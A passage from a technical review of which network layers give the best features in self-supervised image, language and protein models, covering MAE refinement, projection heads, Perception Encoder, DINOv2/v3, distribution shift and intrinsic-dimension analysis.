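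He and colleagues also froze most of the large MAE and trained only its final encoder layer on ImageNet labels. Accuracy rose from 73.5% with a linear probe to 81.0%. Training just the feedforward half of that layer gave 79.1%. The late layers have evidently made much of the class information harder for a linear probe to use without discarding it, since a small nonlinear network can still read it.

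The extra contrastive training in *MIM-Refiner*, introduced earlier, changes the late layers without labels. It uses small networks, called heads, attached to the last 8 layers of the large MAE and the last 12 of the huge one. For an image with vector $z_i$, the method looks up the most similar vector $q_i$ in a queue of recent images and minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp(q_i^\top z_i/\tau)}{\exp(q_i^\top z_i/\tau) + \sum_{j\ne i}\exp(z_j^\top z_i/\tau)}.$$

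All vectors have length one, and the sum runs over the other images in the batch. The loss pulls each image towards its nearest neighbour and pushes it away from the rest. Training with this loss takes 30 epochs for the large and huge MAEs, compared with 1,600 for their original training. The table gives k-NN accuracy at the encoder's output.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, base | 51.1 | 76.6 | 25.5 |
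| MAE, large | 60.6 | 81.5 | 20.9 |
| MAE, huge | 58.1 | 82.3 | 24.2 |
| MAE, 2 billion parameters | 67.1 | 83.2 | 16.1 |
| CrossMAE, large | 53.4 | 79.9 | 26.5 |

After the extra training, accuracy rises through the late layers and the reconstruction loss there gets worse. Changing the training therefore changed how accuracy varies with depth, which comparing finished models could not have shown.

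Most of the gain must come from the contrastive loss building new features on top of those already in the encoder, rather than from repairing a decline. The base model gained more than the large one, although base models decline less. In Bootleg's curves, the best layer of a base MAE reaches somewhere near 47%, so the refinement could not have recovered 76.6% from an existing layer.

For the large data2vec model, a single head on the last layer raised k-NN accuracy from 51.8% to 80.2%. Using eight heads, which also trains intermediate layers directly, added only 0.8 points, bringing accuracy to 81.0%. The gain was larger in the 32-layer version, where accuracy rose from 80.7% with one head to 82.3% with twelve.

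The early layers needed almost no change. Refinement still reached 80.6% with the first 12 of data2vec's 24 layers frozen. The first half of the network therefore already computed the features that the second half needed to group images by class, but the original training had not trained the second half to use them that way.

In another variant, they took the layer with the best k-NN score and replaced every later layer with a copy of it. They set the final weights of each copy's attention and feedforward blocks to zero, so the copies initially passed their input through unchanged. With one contrastive head at the end, the large MAE then reached 81.5%, the same as with the full method, and the huge one reached 81.8%. The weights MAE had learned for its last layers were apparently of little value for recognition, since the researchers could discard them with almost no loss of accuracy.

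How much this matters depends on how many labels are available. With one labelled image per class, the refined large MAE scored 57.8% and the original 14.3%. When the researchers trained the whole network on all the ImageNet labels, the refined model scored 85.6% and the original 85.7%.

### Changing what the model predicts

Bootleg keeps the masking but predicts features from several layers instead of pixels. As in other self-distillation methods, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The teacher processes the whole image, while the encoder processes only the visible patches, and a predictor estimates the teacher's features for the hidden ones. In the 12-layer models, the targets are the teacher's outputs at layers 1, 4, 8 and 12. These four outputs are standardised separately, then joined into one vector.

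Early layers supply targets close to the pixels, and later layers supply more abstract ones. The encoder has to pass information about all these targets to the predictor through its last layer.

*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* tested the effect of the target alone, using small models trained for 300 epochs with the same masks. The probes used the encoder's output, and accuracies are in percent.

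| What the model predicts | Linear probe on the patch average | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 52.9 | 66.7 |
| Layers 1 to 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 |
| Layers 5 to 8 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| Layers 9 to 12 | 60.2 | 69.7 |
| Layers 1, 4, 8 and 12, averaged | 57.2 | 69.8 |
| Layers 1, 4, 8 and 12, joined | 67.8 | 74.4 |

Replacing pixels with the four joined layers improved the linear probe by 14.9 points, which is good evidence that the training target affects how useful the last layer is. But part of the difference between MAE and Bootleg comes from other choices. Switching from MAE's recipe to Bootleg's rectangular masks raised the score from 44.8% to 51.2%, and then changing the targets raised it to 62.4%.

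These experiments, like the one on decoder depth, give results only for the output. The per-layer curves help fill that gap. They are nearly the same for all five methods up to layer 9, so the target probably matters most in the last few layers.

#### A last-layer target gets worse with longer training

Predicting abstract features isn't enough by itself. Bootleg was also trained with the teacher's layer 12 as the only target. Each entry below is a separate run of the small model, scored with a linear probe on the patch average.

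| Training epochs | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 only | 55.0 | 61.0 | 59.3 | 56.7 | 47.9 | 46.8 | 43.8 |
| Layers 1, 4, 8 and 12 | 52.9 | 59.0 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 69.4 |

Training with a single target gives slightly better results for the first 100 epochs, so stopping the comparison there would have led to choosing the wrong method. After that, the single-target score falls by 17 points, while the four-target score keeps improving until about epoch 600.

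The cause here differs from the one proposed for MAE. The teacher is a copy of the encoder, so if the encoder's last layer becomes simpler, the target becomes simpler too and the loss falls. Nothing in the loss opposes this. In the single-target run, the features came to vary in fewer and fewer directions. Targets from early layers make collapse harder because they stay close to the image, and a pixel target can't collapse. A weak last layer can therefore come from a target with too much detail or from one that has lost too much, and we can't tell which from the depth curve alone.

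The training loss is a poor guide to feature quality. With layer 12 as the only target, the loss fell steadily through 1,200 epochs while the features got worse. With four target layers, the overall loss rose from about 0.32 at epoch 700 to 0.38 at the end, while k-NN accuracy was still improving. In that run, the loss for layer 12 kept falling, but the loss for the earlier layers rose because their features had become richer and harder to predict.

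## Contrastive and self-distilled image models: when the last layers help and when they hurt

The layers closest to the training loss make poor features in contrastive and self-distilled models, even though these models don't have to produce pixels. Designers put those layers in a projection head, which they discard after training, and keep the rest of the network, called the trunk. Researchers disagree about whether the trunk's last layers help or hurt, partly because they have tested different tasks on different images.

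### Why the head loses information

Both kinds of training reward the network for giving matching outputs to two altered views of an image, which usually differ in cropping and colour. If the outputs matched perfectly for every pair, they couldn't depend on anything the alterations change, such as an object's colour, size or position in the frame.

A linear model shows how this happens. Suppose the trunk computes two independent features for each view, both with a variance of 1. The content $s$ is the same in both views of an image, while the alterations pick a new colour $c$ at random for each view. The head outputs $z = as + bc$. The expected squared distance between two outputs is

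$$\mathbb{E}\,(z-z')^2 = \begin{cases} 2b^2 & \text{for two views of the same image,}\\ 2a^2+2b^2 & \text{for views of different images.}\end{cases}$$

Contrastive training makes the first distance small compared with the second, so it drives $b$ to zero. A probe on $z$ then can't recover the colour at all.

The trunk can keep the colour feature $c$ because the loss $L$ applies to the head's output. By the chain rule, $\partial L/\partial c = b\,\partial L/\partial z$, which vanishes once $b = 0$. Without a head, the loss would apply directly to the trunk's features, and the views could match only if the trunk dropped $c$.

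Real heads are nonlinear and alterations change colours only within limits, so the head's output can retain some colour information. But a probe that tells flowers or birds apart by their colouring should do better on the trunk's output than on the head's.

### Probing through the trunk and the head

In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a three-layer head and fitted linear probes along both the trunk and the head. With self-supervised training, the probes' ImageNet accuracy was up to 30 points lower at the end of the head than at the trunk's output, whereas with supervised training it was highest at the end of the head.

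The trunk's pooled output and the head's layers all have 2,048 features, so a narrower output can't explain the drop. Results also varied little across three runs of each method.

Removing the whole head, as most users do, is not always best. The best layer depended on the probe's labels even when the network stayed the same:

| Training | Probe task | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ImageNet, all labels | Trunk output |
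| SimCLR | ImageNet, 1% of labels | First head layer |
| SimCLR | Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | First head layer |
| SimCLR | Rendered scenes of simple objects (CLEVR) | First head layer |
| Supervised | ImageNet | Last head layer |
| Supervised | Types of scene (Places) | Second head layer |
| Supervised | Rendered scenes of simple objects (CLEVR) | Second head layer |

For SimCLR, the best layer for probing was one layer later when fewer ImageNet labels were used. The first layer of the projection head may group similar images more tightly while losing some detail. With about 13 labelled images per class, the tighter grouping may help a probe more than the lost detail hurts it.

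Bordes and colleagues tested which layers encode particular properties by rendering 3D objects with varied rotation, floor colour, and spotlight colour and position. After SimCLR training, linear regression predicted these properties best from layers before the head. Rotation was best predicted from the trunk's fourth block and spotlight colour from its third. In a network trained with labels to predict rotation, the last layer was best for rotation, but spotlight position was best predicted from three to five layers earlier.

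Probe accuracy in the head is also a poor guide for tuning the trunk. When Bordes and colleagues varied SimCLR's temperature, or the learning rates of two other self-supervised methods, probe accuracy changed a great deal in the head but barely at the trunk's output.

#### Changing which images have to match

If the head loses information because the training task ignores it, changing the matching pairs should change what the head loses. Bordes and colleagues tested this by keeping SimCLR's loss and changing only the pairs. In one version, two images matched if they belonged to the same ImageNet class. Probes on the head then reached much higher ImageNet accuracy than probes on the trunk, whether they used 1%, 10% or all of the labels.

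That version uses the same labels as the probe, so its success on ImageNet is not very surprising. Another version needed no labels and paired each image with its nearest neighbour in the feature space of a network already trained with ordinary self-supervision. On several tasks, this considerably reduced the trunk's advantage over the head.

The researchers also trained a generative model to produce images from the activations at each layer. When the input was a golden retriever, images generated from the last layers of an ordinary SimCLR head no longer showed the right breed. The breed stayed the same at every layer when training used pairs of different images from the same ImageNet class. Matching two different dogs from the same class requires information about the breed, which isn't needed to match two views of one dog.

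These experiments are good evidence that the training task determines what information the head discards, but they don't show how far this loss extends into the trunk.

### Conflicting depth curves in the trunk

Public checkpoints of self-distilled models usually leave out the head, so the last layer in a sweep is normally the trunk's last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that ImageNet accuracy rose all the way to the final layer in DINOv2, MAE, the masked model BEiT and a supervised vision transformer. Only AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, peaked midway. They concluded that sequential prediction makes the middle layers best.

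That conclusion was too broad, because the larger masked autoencoders described earlier don't predict patches in sequence, yet their features also get worse in the late layers. A few months later, *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported early peaks in a contrastive model as well.

Like CLIP, Perception Encoder is trained to match images with their captions. Its contrastive loss pulls an image's vector towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. Captions carry human knowledge, so this isn't self-supervision in the strictest sense. The largest version has 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters, and it was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and then on 22 million videos.

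Perception Encoder's output is excellent for classification. On ImageNet it scores 86.8% with a k-NN probe and 89.5% with a linear probe, against 83.5% and 86.5% for the largest DINOv2. Other tasks do better with earlier layers. Bolya and colleagues froze several models and tested every layer on video object tracking, semantic segmentation, and indoor depth estimation.

Each table cell gives the best layer's score, the last layer's score and, in brackets, which layer was best. Higher is better for tracking and segmentation, and lower is better for depth error. SigLIP 2 combines image-text matching with captioning and other losses.

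| Model | Tracking | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 39.4 / 37.1 (17 of 24) | 39.4 / 38.3 (19 of 24) | 0.366 / 0.397 (19 of 24) |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 43.5 / 38.8 (32 of 40) | 42.1 / 41.3 (34 of 40) | 0.302 / 0.324 (34 of 40) |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 56.8 / 42.8 (32 of 50) | 41.5 / 38.6 (44 of 50) | 0.249 / 0.309 (39 of 50) |
| AIMv2, 2.7 billion parameters | 54.7 / 29.3 (13 of 24) | 41.6 / 31.9 (20 of 24) | 0.311 / 0.326 (16 of 24) |
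| DINOv2, large | 58.7 / 58.2 (23 of 24) | 47.3 / 47.3 (24 of 24) | 0.297 / 0.308 (23 of 24) |
| DINOv2, giant | 58.5 / 58.5 (40 of 40) | 48.7 / 48.4 (37 of 40) | 0.279 / 0.290 (27 of 40) |

Using Perception Encoder's last layer instead of its best one lowers the tracking score by 14 points and raises depth error by 24%. For the giant DINOv2, using the last layer doesn't lower the tracking score and raises depth error by only 4%, even though its best layer for depth is layer 27 of 40.

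DINOv2's performance declines steeply in its later layers on tasks further from its training. When Bolya and colleagues connected its frozen layers to a language model and asked questions about text in images, the results peaked in the middle of the network and dropped sharply by the end. Skean and colleagues' finding that DINOv2 improves up to its last layer therefore holds for ImageNet classification but not for every use of the model.

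*DINOv3* reports results for all 40 layers of its 7-billion-parameter model, and they show both patterns. ImageNet classification, segmentation and classification on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, improved smoothly with depth. Depth estimation, tracking and matching points on 3D objects peaked around layer 32. Even on those tasks, the best layer was only slightly better than the last, and *DINOv3* describes the last layer as a good default.

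### What Perception Encoder's late layers do

Of the three tasks in the table, segmentation uses a linear probe, depth uses a larger trained network, and tracking uses no trained decoder. Tracking matches patches between video frames by comparing their vectors directly, which helps explain why it peaks so early.

Bolya and colleagues looked at the attention patterns around the peak. Up to layer 32, patches attend mostly to their surroundings. From layer 33 on, every patch also attends to a few background patches, which the network apparently uses to store information about the whole image. A patch vector with this shared information is less specific to its own part of the scene. Unlike a direct comparison of vectors, a trained decoder can separate the two kinds of information.

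Tasks with a trained decoder peak later, at around layer 40, so the information about the whole image must be useful to them. The timing fits the explanation well, but this is only a correlation. A direct test would prevent patches from attending to those background positions and check whether tracking stays good after layer 32.

#### Changes to training

Changing the training gives stronger evidence that the late layers serve the training task. Bolya and colleagues started from a standard 24-layer CLIP model and added their improvements one by one, testing how well frozen layers supported object detection. Together, the changes raised the best layer's score by almost 10 points. The last layer's score stopped improving after the first change, which was to start training on small images and raise the resolution in stages. Larger batches and a higher learning rate, which help the model fit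 its contrastive loss, did not improve the best layer.

One of the changes added an attention block after the last layer to combine the patch vectors into the image's final vector. This moved the best layer deeper and changed the shape of the whole curve. The block may do work that the trunk's last layers would otherwise do, much as a deeper decoder does for a masked autoencoder. If so, it doesn't do all of that work, because the finished 24-layer model still had its best detection features about six layers before the output. The six-layer figure is slightly imprecise because the researchers tested only even-numbered layers.

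They also trained the largest model further to bring good features to its output. For spatial tasks, they trained the last layer to reproduce the features from the original model's layer 41 and the patch similarities found by SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects. The last layer's tracking score rose from 42.8 to 61.5 and its segmentation score from 38.6 to 48.9.

No layer of the original model scored that high, so the extra training did more than move existing features. Copying layer 41 alone gave good results for segmentation, depth and detection but not for tracking, as one would expect if layer 41 already lacks the local detail that tracking needs.

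For language tasks, the researchers connected one of three Perception Encoder layers to a language model through a small network. They trained the encoder and the small network but kept the language model's weights fixed. Each row below shows a single configuration, with scores averaged over several benchmarks.

| Layer attached | Questions about text and charts | Writing captions |
|---|---|---|
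| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 |

Perception Encoder's last layer is by far the worst for reading text and slightly the best for captions. The model was trained to match images to captions, so its last layers do best on the task most like its training. The one-point lead for captions could be noise, but the nine-point gap for reading text is much larger than the other differences.

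### Does a mismatch in the data cause the decline?

Performance might also decline in a model's last layers because the test images differ from its training images (distribution shift). ImageNet is a poor test of this. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the models in Skean and colleagues' comparison had ImageNet among their training data.

#### Before and after fine-tuning

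In March 2026, Odonnat and colleagues probed the CLS token at every layer of a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, trained with supervision on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. They used 11 datasets, including CIFAR-10 and copies of it with added noise, blur or snow. The late layers did well on photographs of flowers, but on the noisier images accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell.

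They then fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset and probed it again. The interior peaks disappeared, and accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. They concluded that distribution shift is the main cause of the decline.

The fine-tuning experiment doesn't isolate unfamiliar images as the cause of the interior peak. Fine-tuning trains the network on the new images, but it also trains the last layer to predict the labels that the probe will use. Accuracy should then be highest at the last layer whether the original problem was unfamiliar images or an unsuitable training task. A better test would continue the original self-supervised training on the new images, without the probe's labels. If the interior peak then disappeared, unfamiliar images would be the likely cause.

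Their measure of shift is also rough, because they ordered the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning. In the later extension of the study, this accuracy was 99.2% for flowers, 99.0% for CIFAR-10, 97.2% for CIFAR-10 with altered contrast and 89.6% for CIFAR-10 with speckle noise. Noise makes images less familiar, but it also destroys information about the object that training can't recover.

#### Corrupting only the test images

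In a more controlled experiment from the later extension, Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. They did this for 15 models, including DINOv2 and DINOv3. As the corruption got worse, the best features came from earlier layers, and their advantage over the last layer's residual stream grew.

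Here the network, the labels and the probe's training images stay the same, so the shift in the peak must come from the corruption. The best depth in this experiment is taken over both layers and locations within each layer, so it may differ from the peak of an ordinary residual-stream sweep.

The experiment also measures a different kind of shift, because the probe is trained on clean images and tested on corrupted ones. It can fail because corruption moves the activations away from those in its training data. A probe trained on corrupted images might still separate the classes using the late layers. The result is therefore most relevant to someone who will train a classifier on clean images and use it on lower-quality ones.

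Bordes and colleagues had found a milder effect in a supervised ResNet-50 with a head, also using probes trained on clean images. On clean images, the last head layer was best. On corrupted ImageNet images, the first head layer, two layers earlier, had the lowest average error at 58.0%. The error was 59.0% at the last head layer and 63.3% at the trunk's output, just before the head.

Odonnat and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) that intermediate layers help in vision transformers, particularly under distribution shift.

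#### Comparing datasets and model families

The extension also measured the accuracy gained on 18 datasets by choosing the best layer and location instead of the last layer's residual stream. The table shows some results for the large 24-layer models.

| Dataset | DINOv2, last layer | Possible gain | DINOv3, last layer | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 0.1 | 98.8 | 0.1 |
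| Pet breeds | 91.4 | 1.4 | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Sketches | 73.9 | 2.8 | 77.4 | 1.4 |
| Aircraft models | 70.3 | 6.5 | 78.9 | 4.1 |
| Quick line drawings (Quickdraw) | 59.6 | 8.4 | 61.0 | 7.0 |
| Cells under a microscope (RxRx1) | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

DINOv3's smooth rise on ImageNet doesn't extend to every classification task. On Quickdraw, Odonnat and colleagues report that intermediate layers clearly beat the last one in all four model families they tested.

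Across the 18 datasets, the possible gain had a rank correlation of 0.87 with difficulty, defined as the average error at the last layer. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because easy datasets are bound to show small gains. If the last layer is already right 99% of the time, no other choice can add more than one point.

Difficulty is also distinct from distribution shift. The aircraft dataset consists of ordinary photographs whose classes differ in small details, yet it gains more than the sketch dataset, whose images look much less like photographs. For both models, the whole gain on sketches came from reading the feedforward activation in the last layer, without using an earlier layer. The shift explanation could still hold if the training data contained many sketches and few aircraft close-ups in the style of labelled datasets, but supporting it would require evidence about the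 training data.

Choosing the best layer and location also helped less in model families trained on more data. It removed 15.7% of the errors for the supervised models, 12.1% for DINOv2, 10.8% for AIMv2 and 7.6% for DINOv3. Training data ranged from about 0.25 trillion image tokens for the supervised models to 3.9 trillion for DINOv3. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that more training data might leave fewer unfamiliar images. But two unrelated rankings of four families would match by chance one time in 24, and these families also differ in training task, architecture and data quality. The researchers call these findings observational rather than causal.

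#### The peak can move without any new images

In their rendered-object experiment, Bordes and colleagues trained and probed a SimCLR network on the same kind of scenes. The best layer for predicting rotation was the fourth block, while the best for predicting the spotlight's colour was the third. Unfamiliar images can't easily explain this difference, because only the property to predict had changed.

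They also trained a supervised network on 250 ImageNet classes and probed it on other sets of 250 classes. Accuracy on the original classes was highest in the head, but for every new set the best layer was at or next to the trunk's output. The new images came from the same collection of photographs as the originals, so image style changed much less than the distinctions the probe had to make.

Unfamiliar images and unfamiliar distinctions probably both matter. The peak can move when only the images change, as in the corruption experiment, or when only the labels change, as with the rendered objects.

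### How the task moves the peak

*Teaching Matters*, the comparison of vision transformers mentioned earlier, tested features on tasks including classification, image retrieval and matching points between images. The best layer depended on both the task and how the model was trained. Newer models show the same dependence, though its strength varies a great deal.

Depth estimation results differ between two sizes of DINOv3, both tested on images from NYU Depth. In the 7-billion-parameter model, performance peaks around layer 32 of 40. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) tested the smaller 24-layer model, DINOv3 Large, by fitting a linear regression from patch vectors to scene depth on 100 photographs of rooms. The fit kept improving in later layers.

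DINOv2 shows a similar difference in Bolya and colleagues' results, with a peak at layer 27 of 40 in the giant model and layer 23 of 24 in the large one. In both families, the smaller model was trained to imitate the larger one, so it may have had to compute in 24 layers what the larger model computes in 40, leaving fewer layers after the point where geometry is easiest to read. However, the smaller models differ from the larger ones in both depth and the use of imitation, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Scores near the peaks are also close, which makes the exact peak layers less certain.

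DINO and DINOv2 also differ across layers when the task is to label single patches. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* reports that DINOv2 does worse than DINO in the earlier layers, but for harder kinds of object it catches up at layer 10 and then does much better. For buses, the overlap between the areas DINOv2 predicts and the true areas rises from 0.059 at layer 9 to 0.729 at layer 12. A supervised transformer behaves much like DINO, though its accuracy drops more in the last two layers.

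A difference in training loss may explain this. DINO trains only a summary of the whole image, whereas DINOv2 also trains the vectors of individual patches by hiding some patches and predicting the teacher's output for them. This directly encourages its last layers to produce informative patch vectors. DINOv2 also had about a hundred times as many training images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

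Even with DINOv3, the last layers can be the wrong choice for small local details. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) looks for defects in photographs of manufactured goods after seeing one normal example. It trains a small attention network on frozen DINOv3 features. Layer 10 gave the best overall results, with an area under the ROC curve of 96.1% for telling defective items from normal ones (guessing gives 50%). Layers 9 and 11 came close, while layers 6 and 12 did worse. A scratch on a metal part changes a few patches but not the kind of object, so a layer that represents the object well may still represent the scratch poorly.

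## Where the best layer lies in language, speech and protein models

Most large language models learn by predicting the next token, and their final layer has only that job. If $x_n$ is the last token's vector after the final layer, the model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_n)\right),$$

where $U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Take a customer review that breaks off after "The battery died in two days and I want my". The final vector has to make "money" likely and "dog" unlikely. It needs to separate complaints from praise, or phones from cameras, only where this changes the next word.

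In the middle layers, attention makes each token's vector available to all later tokens, whose predictions may depend on the topic, tone or grammar of the text so far. No attention block uses the vector after the final layer, so it affects the training objective only through the next token's probabilities. General features may therefore form in the middle layers and then be replaced by a prediction of the next token. This doesn't determine how much is lost, because the residual stream carries earlier content forward unless later layers overwrite it.

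### Text models

Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several text models on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark of text embeddings. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which predicts masked tokens; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a memory it updates token by token. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often around the middle. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%.

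Only ten of the 32 tasks are classification, for which the benchmark fits a logistic regression. The others are clustering, reranking, finding duplicates and rating how similar two sentences are. These depend directly on distances between vectors, which a few very large features can distort in the late layers. This may partly explain why the gains are larger than the half point Odonnat and colleagues' linear probes gained from reading the residual stream at 60% depth. The two studies also differ in models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

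In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) followed the same texts through 31 models without using labels. At each layer they found the directions along which the texts varied most, and measured how sharply these directions turned from layer to layer. The sharpest turn came at 56% of the depth on average in text encoders and at 78% in base language models such as Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. This is consistent with next-token predictors reorganising their features later, but a sharp turn can make features better or worse.

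### Scoring a layer without labels

Skean and colleagues also looked for properties that could explain why middle layers do well.

**Entropy** measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z$, compute $K = ZZ^\top$, and divide each eigenvalue of $K$ by their sum to get shares $p_i$. Then

$$S(K) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

and $\exp(S)$ is roughly the number of directions in use. Two equal shares give 2 directions, while shares of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.06. Prompt entropy applies the formula to the tokens of one text, and dataset entropy applies it to the mean-pooled vectors of many texts.

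**Curvature** is the average angle by which the path from token to token turns. With $v_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$ for the token vectors $z_1,\dots,z_T$ of one text,

$$\bar C = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{k=1}^{T-2}\arccos\frac{v_{k+1}^\top v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}.$$

A straight path has a curvature of 0, and a path that turns a right angle at every token has a curvature of $\pi/2$.

**Augmentation invariance** measures whether a text keeps its position when someone adds typing errors. Skean and colleagues made two corrupted copies of every text by splitting words and changing characters. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the vectors of text $i$'s two copies, scaled to length one. The contrastive loss InfoNCE is low if each copy is closer to its partner than to the copies of other texts:

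$$\text{InfoNCE} = -\frac1N\sum_i \log\frac{\exp(a_i^\top b_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(a_i^\top b_j/\tau)}.$$

LiDAR treats each text as a class of its own. It compares the scatter $\Sigma_b$ between texts with the scatter $\Sigma_w$ among copies of the same text, and counts the directions in which the texts stand apart:

$$\text{LiDAR} = \exp S\left(\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\right).$$

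DiME asks how much entropy the correct pairing removes compared with a random one. If $A$ and $B$ are the matrices $K$ for the two sets of copies, $\circ$ multiplies them entry by entry and $\Pi$ puts the texts in a random order, then

$$\text{DiME} = \mathbb{E}_\Pi\, S(A \circ \Pi B\,\Pi^\top) - S(A\circ B).$$

#### How well the measures track accuracy

Skean and colleagues compared each measure with task scores across layers, using a correlation that runs from 0 to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships. In Pythia-410M, all the measures correlated strongly with accuracy, and the strongest were DiME, curvature and InfoNCE. In BERT, the strongest were LiDAR and dataset entropy, so the best measure for one model may not be the best for another. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.43 between Llama 3's prompt entropy and its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice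 exam.

Surprisingly, Pythia layers with higher LiDAR and DiME scores tended to have lower accuracy, although both scores should be high when a layer recognises a text despite its typing errors. Better resistance to typing errors, at least as LiDAR and DiME measure it, therefore can't explain the middle layers' advantage in this model.

The entropy results also don't establish why middle layers outperform the last one. Pythia's prompt entropy dips strongly in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as the model filtering out detail. But BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's is fairly flat, and their middle layers outperform the last one too. Strong correlations are easy to get across two dozen layers of one network, because any two quantities that rise and fall smoothly around the middle will correlate.

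Prompt entropy can dip even if most token vectors stay the same. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, so $\exp(S) = 100$. If one vector becomes 30 times longer, $\exp(S)$ falls to about 2.2, although the other 99 are unchanged. Skean and colleagues found that the drop in entropy appears after the residual additions and is much milder in the attention and feedforward outputs. A few very long vectors in the residual stream could explain this as well as filtering could. Recomputing the entropy with all token vectors scaled to the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

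### Expansion, compression and decoding

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, related the best layer to changes in intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary locally. They studied image GPT and the ESM-2 family of protein language models. ESM-2 treats each amino acid, or residue, in a protein chain as a token and learns to fill in hidden ones.

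#### Measuring dimension from two distances

The method needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density of points is constant nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. In $d$ dimensions, a ball $\mu$ times smaller in radius has $\mu^{-d}$ of the volume, so the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$. On a line, half of the ratios exceed 2. In 20 dimensions, half are below 1.035. For $N$ points with ratios $\mu_i$, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

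$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}.$$

Neighbourhood overlap with the labels is the average share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours that belong to its own class:

$$\chi_k = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbf 1[y_j = y_i].$$

Both are easy to compute by hand for six invented images whose activations lie on a line, with $k=2$.

| Position | Class | Two nearest | $r_1$, $r_2$ | $\log(r_2/r_1)$ | Share in own class |
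|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cat | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 1 | Cat | 0, 4 | 1, 3 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 4 | Cat | 6, 1 | 2, 3 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Dog | 4, 10 | 2, 4 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 10 | Dog | 12, 6 | 2, 4 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 12 | Dog | 10, 6 | 2, 6 | 1.10 | 1 |

The logarithms add up to 5.38, which gives $\hat d = 6/5.38 = 1.1$, close to the true value of 1. The overlap is $5/6 = 0.83$.

Overlap is related to k-NN accuracy but differs from it. If 60% of every input's neighbours belonged to its own class, the overlap would be 0.6, but k-NN accuracy by majority vote would be 100%.

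#### Three phases

Valeriani and colleagues mean-pooled the activations at each layer and used Euclidean distances. In ESM-2, the depth of the network falls into three parts:

1. **Expansion.** Over roughly the first third of the layers, intrinsic dimension climbs to a peak of 20 to 32, depending on model size, and then drops. Neighbours change fast. Only about half of an input's neighbours are still its neighbours one layer later.
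2. **Compression.** The dimension settles between 5 and 7 and stays there for more than half of the network. In the larger models, consecutive layers share over 90% of neighbours.
3. **Decoding.** In the last layers the dimension rises again towards its value at the input, and the neighbours rearrange once more.

The researchers tested which phase had the most useful features by measuring the overlap between a protein's nearest neighbours and its remote homologs, which are proteins with a common ancestor and similar structure but very different sequences. The overlap rose during expansion, reached about 0.8 on the plateau and fell to 0.4 at the last layer.

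Image GPT shows a similar pattern, with a less distinct plateau. Its dimension peaks early, falls to a local minimum of about 22 at 40% of the depth and, in the two larger models, rises to a second, lower peak. Overlap with ImageNet classes is highest near the minimum, at 0.35 in the largest model. The linear probes described earlier also did best around the middle of image GPT, so both kinds of probe give roughly the same best layer for this model.

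Valeriani and colleagues compare these transformers to autoencoders that first encode the input into an abstract form and then decode it. During training of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the early peak appeared first, and the plateau fell mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. These findings do not prove that low dimension makes the features good.

### A high-dimensional phase in language models

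In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found useful features at a different point in the curve. They studied five next-token predictors, each with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. They used the last token of 20-token passages and a version of the two-distance method that also works with more distant neighbours.

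Intrinsic dimension had an early peak in all five models. In four of them the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to 23. The peak disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words, and an untrained model had none, so it depends on a trained model processing real language.

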